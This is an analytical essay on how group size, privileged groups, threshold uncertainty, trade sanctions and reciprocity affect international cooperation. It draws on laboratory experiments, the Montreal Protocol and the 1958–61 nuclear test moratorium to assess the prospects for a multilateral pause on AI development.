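A firm that cheats on an agreement raises its profit by about an eighth if it has one partner and by more than half if it has three. Each firm in a group of four also loses more if the agreement collapses, but not enough to offset the larger gain from cheating.

Giving to a pot differs from holding back output in a market in two ways. Keeping a token earns a player the same extra amount however much the others give. In the market, cheating is more profitable when the other firms hold back, because an extra unit sells for about 50 when all four firms show restraint and about 20 when they compete. Rivals can also undo a firm's restraint by producing more, whereas nobody can take another player's token out of the pot. A pause shares both features of the market to the extent that it resembles a cartel, since a lead in AI is worth most when everyone else has stopped.

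Incentives don't explain the whole effect of group size. Nosenzo and colleagues cite experiments in which prices were higher with two sellers than with three or more, even though theory predicts the same price in both cases. Practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude either. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let players continue for 1,200 periods and confirmed an earlier finding that pairs learn to collude, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

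However, the players' inability to communicate may have mattered. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites two further studies that found more collusion in smaller markets, and players could not communicate in either study. Governments can talk to each other, so the difference between groups of two and four may be smaller for them.

### Punishment in privileged groups

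In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2007) created Olson's privileged groups in the laboratory. Each group had three members, who each received 20 tokens a round. In ordinary groups, everyone got back half a token for each token that anyone gave. In privileged groups, one randomly chosen member got back one and a half, and so gained by giving everything even if the others gave nothing. This member had no more tokens to give than the others, and was larger only in how much they benefited from each token given.

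In some groups, players could also punish each other. After seeing what each member had given, a player could spend one token to take three from another player. The table shows average contributions per round.

| Tokens given | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole ordinary group, out of 60 | 12.6 | 47.2 |
| Whole privileged group, out of 60 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| Each member of an ordinary group, out of 20 | 4.2 | 15.7 |
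| Each low-benefit member of a privileged group, out of 20 | 4.5 | 9.3 |

Without punishment, Olson's prediction was roughly right. Privileged groups gave twice as much as ordinary ones, and almost all of the difference came from the member with the high return. With punishment, that advantage disappeared. Ordinary groups gave more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant with only six groups of each kind. There is stronger evidence that punishment raised low-benefit members' contributions less in privileged groups than in ordinary ones.

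Reuben and Riedl attribute the weak response partly to how high-benefit members punished, which depended little on who had given less. Low-benefit members who gave little also reacted less to punishment than free riders in ordinary groups did. They may have thought they didn't deserve it, since the member punishing them profited from every token they gave. Punishment raised the high-benefit member's earnings from 42 to 52 tokens a round and lowered the others' from 29 to 24, so it ended the exploitation of the great by the small without making the group significantly richer.

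When the high-benefit members could not punish, they gave less after rounds in which the others had given little, although they lost half a token for each one they held back. Olson thought that holding back in this way would rarely make sense, so a large member's threat to withdraw may be more believable than Olson's algebra suggests. But a government that would itself gain from a pause might get little credit for pausing, and others might resent its sanctions.

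Punishment can work in much larger groups. Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2021) compared groups of 4 and 40 with the same return per token and found that punishment produced larger gains in the groups of 40. Getting people to adopt sanctions may be harder. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let players decide whether to set up institutions that could punish free riders or enforce promises. Such institutions had often helped groups in earlier small-group experiments, but they almost never formed successfully when groups grew from four members to eight or twelve. This supports Ostrom's point that making the rules is itself a collective action problem, and suggests that small numbers help most when the rules are being made.

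### A disaster with a known or unknown threshold

In the public goods game, each token does the same amount of good. Some dangers instead have a threshold beyond which disaster follows. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how 400 students in groups of ten responded to such a threshold. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

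The players can prevent the disaster if each buys 15 chips, which costs €6 per player. A player who leaves out the five expensive chips saves €5 but triggers the €15 loss, so nobody gains by cheating. It is also stable for everyone to buy nothing, because one player can buy only 20 chips, too few to prevent the disaster alone. When the threshold is known, the players are therefore in an assurance game.

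In other groups, a computerised wheel chose a threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. Each chip after the hundredth reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary benefit added. A player who bought an expensive chip paid €1 and gained only €0.20, although the ten players together gained €2. Uncertainty about the threshold turned the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

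Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution before buying any chips, but neither was binding. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster, including all ten that knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In each of the two groups that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was unknown, all 20 groups suffered the disaster, and 16 of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it. Groups with an unknown threshold proposed higher targets than the others but bought only about half as many chips, and most of their players broke their pledges.

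Later experiments make the result less stark. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* found that groups can cope with a narrow range of possible thresholds, but cooperation fails once the range passes a certain width. An uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to research reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

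Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its developer loses control of it, so a pause looks more like the game with an unknown threshold. A treaty can set an exact limit on training runs, which makes cheating easier to identify. But a government that trained a model slightly above the limit would have no reason to expect disaster, unlike a player who left the group one chip short of 150.

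### Students and governments

The stakes in these experiments were small, with average earnings of about £12 in Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment, €14 in Reuben and Riedl's and €15 in the large German groups. People can easily be generous to strangers when they risk a few cents a round, but a government that fears for its security may not be. So the results that depend on generosity, such as a hundred people giving 40% of their tokens, are the least likely to hold for states. The success of groups that knew the threshold is more relevant, because each player gained by complying if the others did.

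Nearly all the players were students, and professionals may behave differently. One of the market studies also tested managers, and among them the difference between two firms and three was not statistically significant. The players also acted only for themselves, whereas a negotiator acts for a country whose legislature may reject the agreement. None of these experiments included anything like this.

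Most experiments on group size also have a fixed number of rounds, as Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) point out. Cooperation tends to collapse at the end, and even the pairs who had given about three-quarters of their tokens gave only 27% in the last round. Isaac and colleagues found that contributions declined more slowly when players had 40 or 60 rounds ahead of them instead of ten. Governments have no scheduled last round, which should help them keep an agreement unless one of them expects a breakout to give it a permanent lead.

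## The ozone treaty and a country that gained by acting alone

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. This protects people in every country, so keeping the layer intact is a collective good. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, could destroy it. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community (EEC) signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The parties later replaced the cut with a ban, and almost every country joined. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

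The Montreal Protocol required restraint, as an AI pause would. But its dominant member, the United States, expected to gain from restraining itself even if no other country did.

### The producers

Few firms made CFCs. The United States had five producers of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used to put out fires), and several more operated abroad, according to Federal Trade Commission staff (FTC 1988). DuPont, the market leader, made a quarter of the world's CFCs, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*. When the US government later shared out allowances for CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs, DuPont's baseline was 32 million kilograms, ahead of Allied-Signal with 23 million and Elf Atochem with 22 million (Code of Federal Regulations).

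Production was also concentrated in a few places. *US Production of Group I CFCs*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), puts American output in 1986 at 311,000 tonnes, weighted by the damage each type does to ozone. That was roughly three-tenths of world use, which the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated at about a million tonnes. The EEC produced about 300,000 tonnes of the two most common CFCs in 1981, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985). Together, the US and the EEC probably made well over half of the world's supply. The Soviet Union and China had their own producers, and an industry survey from UNEP (1982) mentions companies in India and Argentina.

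Most CFCs escape into the air while people are using or discarding products containing them, and there are too many users to monitor. The negotiators therefore chose to control each country's production, imports and exports (McDonald 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*).

### What the United States expected to gain

In August 1988 the EPA compared a world without controls to one where only the United States met the Protocol's limits and one where most countries did. The money figures below are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

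| | No controls | United States alone | Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | 0 | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 0 | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2075 | 50% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

In Olson's terms, a group is privileged if one member's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Acting alone, the United States would have received a benefit of $1,373 billion at a cost of $21 billion, a ratio of 65 to 1. Even under the EPA's less favourable assumptions, which put the cost at $40 billion, the benefit was 34 times the cost. The countries that shared the ozone layer were therefore a privileged group, and Hardin's k was 1. The United States was dominant in both benefit and capacity.

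Nearly all the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them far in the future. EPA valued each life at $3 million and discounted future benefits by only 2% a year. At 6%, the value of the lives saved by the treaty drops to $54 billion and the cost to $5 billion. If acting alone still brought 38% of the treaty's benefit, as in the table, it would be worth about $21 billion, four times the cost. The result of Olson's test therefore doesn't depend on the low discount rate.

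EPA published these figures after the United States had signed, so they can't have caused the decision, but officials already had similar evidence. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), a memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers dated 15 May 1987, cited an estimate that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous".

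Sunstein thinks that such calculations explain why the United States pushed for the ozone treaty and later rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The country was a leading source of both kinds of pollution, but prominent studies found that Kyoto would cost it much more than it would gain. Daniel Magraw, replying to a shorter version of Sunstein's article, objected that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that governments may have other motives. Public feeling certainly mattered, as American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after the first warnings, and in 1978 the government banned most CFC sprays, long before anyone had produced the table above. Still, the contrast with Kyoto suggests that being able to greatly reduce a danger does little to make a country act unless it also expects to benefit.

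### Why acting alone was not enough

The EPA expected world CFC use to grow about sevenfold by 2050 without controls, mostly outside the United States. Cuts by the United States alone would have delayed the damage, but by 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as if the country had done nothing. As Olson warned, one member acting alone may provide far less than the group needs.

Something similar had already happened after the American ban on sprays. Companies that reported their output made 813,000 tonnes of the two most common CFCs in 1974 and less than 600,000 in 1982. By 1987 their output was back to 806,000 tonnes, mainly because use had grown in other countries and in other applications.

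Production could also move. If American plants had to close while foreign ones stayed open, customers could import CFCs or refrigerators containing them. DuPont warned that manufacturers would relocate to countries outside the treaty unless participation was as broad as possible. EPA's estimate of a $1,373 billion benefit from the United States acting alone doesn't account for this, because EPA assumed that foreign output would grow at the same rate as without controls. The true benefit could therefore have been smaller, but acting alone would still have been worthwhile unless relocation eliminated 98% of it. The threat of relocation was still a reason for the country to seek a treaty, and a strong one for American chemical firms.

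Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, because key countries gained by acting alone. This is true of the United States but not of every country. European governments doubted the science and feared for their chemical industries. Developing countries wanted cheap refrigeration, and those with mostly dark-skinned populations faced less risk of skin cancer. Several of these governments needed another reason to join.

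### Why self-enforcing agreements tend to stay small

No authority can force a country to sign a treaty or to stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied what countries can achieve without such an authority. In the simplest form of his theory, a coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

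In an invented example, ten identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 6, and each country's cut is worth 2.5 to every country, including itself. A coalition of two would not cut pollution, because each member would gain 5 and pay 6. In a coalition of three, each member gains 7.5 and pays 6, for a net gain of 1.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting and the leaver would get nothing, so all three stay. A fourth country gets 7.5 by staying out and would get 10 − 6 = 4 by joining, so it stays out. The coalition therefore stops at three, although every country would get 19 if all ten cut pollution.

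If each cut is worth only 1.1 to each country, it takes six members to make cutting worthwhile, and the coalition is twice as large.

| Value of one cut to each country | Stable number of members | Total gain from that coalition | Total gain if all ten cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 6 | 30 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 57 | 190 |

The coalition achieves 60% of the possible gain when cooperation is worth little, and only 30% when it is worth a lot. When each cut is more valuable, a smaller group can benefit from making cuts, so the rest can stay out without causing the agreement to collapse. The stable number of members in this example is Hardin's k. When k is low, a few countries can get started, but in this example no more will join them.

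Barrett's own models are more general. In one of them, countries play the same game indefinitely and can use only punishments they would not later agree to call off. He found that agreements improve little on independent action when many countries share the resource.

Trade can change the result. Suppose that trade between any two of the ten countries is worth 1 to each, and that coalition members refuse to trade with outsiders. A country then loses its trade with outsiders if it joins and with members if it stays out. The table shows what one country gets when each cut is worth 2.5 and the existing members keep cutting whether or not it joins.

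| Other countries already in | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 7.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 15 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 7 | 14 | 17.5 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 19 | 22.5 | 19 | 13.5 |

Without a ban on trade with non-members, a country always does better by staying out. With the ban, it does better by joining once seven others have joined, so an agreement among all ten countries is stable. Having no agreement is also stable, because a small coalition that cuts itself off from most of its trading partners does badly. The ban turns a free-rider problem into an assurance game, in which countries need some way to reach seven members together.

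### How the treaty brought other countries in

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs and related goods with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out to protect its CFC industry would lose customers for its CFCs and risk losing customers for its refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties also agreed to discourage transfers of CFC technology to outside countries and loans or subsidies for building plants in those countries. These measures made it less attractive to move production outside the treaty. A ten-member committee examined data from outside countries to decide which of them deserved exemption from the sanctions, according to IIASA (1996), so the pressure fell on countries that kept polluting. Duncan Brack concluded in his 1996 study of the trade rules that they helped significantly to attract signatories, according to Routledge, its publisher.

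The treaty would take effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify without fear of being bound while most of its competitors were free. Under a similar rule in the example above, no country would have to cut pollution or give up trade until eight had signed, and at that point none of the eight would gain by leaving.

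Developing countries got more time. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The treaty let a developing country delay each limit by up to ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person and stayed below that level. American production in 1986 was about 1.3 kg per person.

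Extra time was not enough to get many of them to join. McDonald reported in 1989 that they were waiting for concrete offers of help. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

EPA's figures suggest that the United States had good reason to contribute. In the main estimate, the treaty covers 65% of developing countries' CFC use, and the remaining ozone loss causes American deaths valued at $141 billion. If no more developing countries sign, that figure rises to $201 billion. Getting more of them to join was therefore worth about $60 billion to the United States alone, even though EPA assumed that CFC use would grow more slowly outside the treaty as well. The richer countries' early contributions to the fund were in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

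In the invented example of ten countries, the same approach would work if some countries gained much more than others. A country that gains 20 from a neighbour's cut can pay the neighbour's cost of 6 and still gain 14. But the payments have to depend on the neighbour making the cut, or it can take the money and keep polluting.

### Whether cheap substitutes did most of the work

On another view, the treaty succeeded because CFCs were easy to give up. GESDA, a Geneva foundation, lists the fact that substitutes were close at hand among the reasons for its success. If that view is right, the case shows little about overcoming free riding, because countries would eventually have switched anyway.

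This explanation fits spray cans well. American manufacturers replaced CFCs in most sprays during the 1970s at little cost. Europe had not yet done so, and sprays sold within the EEC in 1979 used 137,000 tonnes of CFCs, equal to about 45% of the Community's CFC output. European governments could therefore meet much of the promised 50% cut by replacing the CFCs in sprays with cheap substitutes that already existed.

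Refrigeration was harder. In March 1988, six months after the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* described a promising coolant called 134a, which contains no chlorine and so does not destroy ozone. DuPont and Allied-Signal, which were both testing replacements, expected the safety tests to take at least five more years.

Dugoua's *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2025) provides the best evidence on whether the treaty or the work on substitutes came first. She compared research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone, and found that the treaty led to a large increase in work on the substitutes. According to a summary of her study, almost all of the science and innovation on them came after Montreal. The comparison rules out a general boom in chemical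 research as the cause, but it is less able to separate the treaty's effect from that of other events that affected only CFCs, such as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and a report of worldwide ozone losses in 1988.

The chemical industry's behaviour also suggests that the treaty and the substitutes depended on each other. DuPont had once dismissed the danger as speculative, but it supported international limits in 1986, as work on replacements was progressing. European officials suspected that American firms had already developed replacements in secret. Sunstein finds DuPont's motives unclear, but he notes that CFCs were not especially profitable and that American firms expected an advantage over foreign ones in selling the replacements. That advantage would be worth much more if every country had to stop buying CFCs. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005)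 describes how the producers entered a global race for the new market after the treaty was signed.

I think cheap substitutes made the first cuts possible, and the treaty brought about much of the later reduction. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* estimates, from about 30 countries' records, that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty. The EPA had predicted even more growth, but a tripling still means that cheap substitutes alone would not have solved the problem. As replacements improved and costs fell, governments tightened the limits, and in 1990 they agreed on a complete phase-out. American CFC production dropped to 676 tonnes by 1996.

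### What a restraint on AI would need

The United States expected to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that it would still have gained if its estimates were badly wrong or if it paid other countries to join. It is far from clear that any government would gain by pausing AI on its own, let alone gain that much.

Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of CFCs released and builds up over decades. A country that halved its output therefore did some good whatever others did, and one that joined ten years late did limited harm. The treaty also survived cheating in the 2010s, when factories in eastern China secretly made CFC-11 despite the ban. Scientists detected the gas in the air, and emissions later fell. A similar delay or violation could defeat an AI pause if a single uncontrolled system were enough to cause a catastrophe.

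Trade sanctions worked on ozone partly because CFCs were a small part of any economy, so access to foreign markets was worth more than the right to make CFCs. Governments could refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside a pause. This would also make it harder for companies to move the forbidden work abroad. The threat might deter a country that has to import its chips. It would be weaker against the United States or China, since other countries could not easily give up trade with either, and each would have to help enforce the ban on the other. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility even in a climate treaty.

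DuPont could also sell a new coolant to its old customers. During a pause, an AI company could keep selling its existing models, but it would have no substitute for the more capable ones it had agreed not to build. The ozone treaty encouraged companies to look for safer chemicals, and a firm limit on dangerous AI systems might likewise encourage them to look for safer ones. But chemists in 1987 knew what a replacement coolant had to do and how to test its safety, while AI researchers have no comparable test for a system more capable than its makers.

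## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons. They had no treaty, inspectors or trade sanctions like those that protected the ozone agreement. When the halt began, they were the only countries that had ever tested a bomb, and two of them were bitter rivals. The moratorium is therefore one of the closest precedents for an AI pause among a few governments. It ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

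### Why reciprocity is easier among few states

In the 1980s many political scientists thought that rival states could cooperate without a world government through reciprocity, with each state answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that reciprocity works better among fewer states. Bargaining is easier, since two governments have one relationship to manage and ten have 45. A small group is also less likely to include a government that cares little about the future, can't tell cheating from compliance, or is too weak at home to respond.

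When only a few states are involved, they can also direct their response at the one that cheated. In the earlier example of five governments, however, abandoning the pause would have hurt the four that kept their word as well as the cheat, and Oye adds that such a response can spread cheating through the whole group. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in an essay in the same journal issue, write that someone must also have enough reason to punish the cheat.

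Whether the threat of a reply is enough depends on how much each government cares about the future. Let R be what a government gets each year while both cooperate, T what it gets in the year it cheats, and P what it gets each year after cooperation collapses. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. Keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

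δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the prisoner's dilemma between governments A and B, T was 4, R was 2 and P was 0, so δ, the weight a government gives next year relative to this year, must be at least 50% for cooperation to hold. δ depends on both the government's patience and the chance that the agreement will last. A government that values next year at 90% of this year, but sees only an even chance that the agreement will survive until then, has a δ of 45% and does better by cheating now. Slow detection raises the required δ. If cheating goes unnoticed for three years, the cheating government collects 4 in each of those years, and δ must be at least about 79%.

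In game theory, groups of any size can cooperate if the players are patient enough, so small numbers help but are not essential. Oye also warned that an agreement among fewer parties usually brings smaller gains and can harm outsiders, who may then undermine it. For example, an embargo on a critical technology can fail if a single supplier stays out.

### When rivals compare their gains

A government may also care how well its rival does. Suppose A subtracts half of B's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 to A, and cheating is worth 4 + 1 = 5, because A counts half of B's loss of 2 as a gain. The threshold for δ rises from 50% to 80%. If A subtracts all of B's payoff, the threshold reaches 100%, so no amount of patience is enough. Even a mild concern of this kind can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, where advancing alone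 was worth only 1, this happens once A subtracts more than a quarter of B's payoff.

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains does the most damage between two rivals and matters less as their number grows. If A compares itself with the average of four rivals and only B takes part in the deal, B's payoff counts for a quarter as much, and the threshold falls from 100% to 67%. Mosher disputes Snidal's argument in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), partly because of how Snidal measures relative gains. If Snidal is right, two rivals can bargain and monitor each other most easily, but they also have the most reason to resent each other's gains.

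### Three governments stop testing

The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American records. An American test in 1954, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and one of the crew died. Less fallout was a collective good because it would benefit people everywhere, but a government that stopped testing alone might fall behind in weapons.

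American officials disagreed about whether to halt nuclear testing. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to continue. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought a halt would improve the country's reputation. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe gave them another reason. It expected the United States to lead in nearly all classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve that lead.

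At the end of that month the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests. Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to send scientists to Geneva to study whether anyone could verify a ban. The scientists met that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or when a suspicious tremor would require an on-site inspection.

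On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two governments did the same. All three hurried through more tests in September and October, and by early November they had stopped. An official American text in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents describes the American halt as unilateral, made on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it held back for another twenty months, although no government had made a binding promise to stop.

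The halt therefore supports the argument that a few rivals can restrain themselves without an enforcer, but reciprocity only partly explains it. American officials also repeatedly advised against testing because of what allies and neutral countries would think, and those countries had no tests of their own to resume in response.

### Three inspections or twenty

Meanwhile, negotiators in Geneva were trying to turn the halt into a permanent ban. Their main difficulty was that a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data showed the two were even harder to tell apart than the scientists had thought. Dulles feared that the announcement would look like a breach of faith. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody discovered the mistake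 for years.

Opponents of a ban also worked out ways to hide a test. In theory, a bomb exploded inside a huge cavern would shake the ground so little that a 100-kiloton test might look like a half-kiloton one. The physicist Robert Bacher told officials that hiding even a 10-kiloton test would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, costing $2–4 million. He doubted this was practical but said the theory had survived severe scrutiny.

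The Soviets at first demanded a veto over inspections. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested fixing the number of visits each year, so that nobody would have to vote on them. The two sides then argued about the number.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

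The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. If five of the hundred were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 68% chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 inspections, 42% with ten, and 14% with three. Good intelligence could improve these odds, and even a 14% chance of exposure might deter a government from cheating. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, was willing to accept an imperfect system that would discourage cheating, but conservative senators wanted a foolproof one.

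By early 1963 Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five inspections, yet two governments facing a nuclear arms race could not bridge the gap between three and five. Fearon offers a general explanation in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). When governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each must live with the terms for years and so has more reason to hold out for better ones.

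Inspections could also harm the Soviet government even if it never cheated. Khrushchev said that the Western governments wanted inspections in order to spy, and Eisenhower did hope that inspections would open up Soviet society. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

### A fourth country starts testing

France was not part of the moratorium. It tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and carried out three more tests by the end of April 1961. Macmillan's government used scientific aid to reassure West African countries alarmed by the tests, according to *Britain, West Africa and ‘The New Nuclear Imperialism’*. Britain, one of the three governments observing the moratorium, was thus helping to limit the political backlash against France for testing.

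Khrushchev complained about France to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, on 7 September 1961, a week after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. According to the Soviet record of their meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1961), he said that France had ignored United Nations resolutions while the world stayed calm. He grouped France with the United States and Britain, and said that the three Western countries together had carried out more tests than the Soviet Union. He saw France's tests as adding to the strength of an opposing alliance.

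Even so, the French tests look more like an excuse for the Soviet Union to resume testing than the main cause. It waited eighteen months after the first French test, and four French explosions could hardly have changed the balance between the superpowers. Khrushchev was also defending himself to a critic of nuclear testing, so he had good reason to blame others.

### The Soviet decision and the American reply

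On 26 July 1961, five weeks before the Soviet tests, Khrushchev met John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. According to a Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev said his scientists wanted to build a 100-megaton bomb and needed test explosions for it. He said he had told them that the Americans might test first, which would help them. McCloy replied that some American scientists were pressing for tests too.

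Khrushchev had reason to expect the Americans to resume testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, were pressing for tests, and Kennedy had told Khrushchev in Vienna that American scientists wanted them. In early August Kennedy told his National Security Council that the country should clearly resume fairly soon, although he planned no tests before 1962. When both sides expect an agreement to end, neither loses much future cooperation by breaking it first.

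The two governments were also in a crisis over West Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' occupation rights in the city, and both sides were preparing their forces. Khrushchev told Nehru that the Soviet Union did not need clean air if the West was going to attack it. He valued the collective good less because he feared for his country's survival.

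The moratorium also favoured the United States because it was ahead, which made the halt attractive in Washington and unattractive in Moscow. A Soviet diplomat put the totals at over a hundred American tests and 70 Soviet ones, though the American total was closer to 200. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin later said that his country had resumed testing because it could not let the Americans keep their advantage. A panel of American experts under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised Kennedy in the summer of 1961 that the United States would keep some technological superiority for a while without testing.

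The Soviets announced at the end of August that they would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. American analysts estimated its force at about 150 kilotons. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests on 3 September, but by 5 September the Soviets had tested twice more, and Kennedy ordered underground tests. On 30 October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb.

The Americans were much less prepared. According to a record in the ICAAD collection, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had said in June that it would be extremely difficult to get tests ready before August. An official chronology held by ICAAD shows that staff were still working out what cable they needed after Kennedy's order. The first American test, on 15 September, had a yield of only 2.6 kilotons, and atmospheric tests did not begin until April 1962. The moratorium had not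 stopped preparations for testing, and the side that prepared more gained a head start. Governments could similarly prepare for a large training run during an AI pause.

The reply also shows that a punishment cannot always be aimed only at the offender. Fallout from an American atmospheric test would drift over countries that had done nothing wrong. Underground tests avoided this, and Kennedy ordered that the first ones release no fallout. But underground testing was slower and more expensive, and most of his advisers wanted to follow the Soviets back into the atmosphere. Moore found in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* (2026) that Britain was reluctant to resume and did so mainly to support the United States.

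The two superpowers carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet head start in testing did not produce a decisive lead, and the Americans had time to respond. In December 1961 American and British experts judged that the United States was still ahead overall, but that the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere.

### The treaty of 1963

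The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and made both more interested in a test ban. But when talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections, so the negotiators turned to a narrower treaty. On 5 August the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground.

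Each government could check the others' compliance from outside their territory. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet explosion of September 1961 almost at once. The treaty did not ban the tests that could be mistaken for earthquakes, so checking Soviet compliance did not require inspections on Soviet territory.

The treaty also reduced the gain from cheating. The parties could keep developing weapons through underground tests, so an illegal test in the atmosphere would add only what they could not learn underground. In the repeated game, if the payoff for cheating falls from 4 to 2.5 while cooperation is still worth 2 and collapse 0, the threshold for δ drops from 50% to 20%.

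France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy had hoped a treaty would put pressure on China to stop its nuclear programme, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France carried out 50 in the South Pacific. The three original parties still did not resume atmospheric testing. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw if another country's tests threatened its security, so they were not bound to keep the ban regardless of what outsiders did. Most of the roughly 105 other countries that signed had no tests to give up.

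### What broke the moratorium

The same three governments had to restrain themselves under both the moratorium and the 1963 treaty, so the number of governments can't explain why the moratorium failed and the treaty lasted. France's absence isn't a good explanation either, because outsiders tested far more after 1963 than they had during the moratorium, and the treaty survived.

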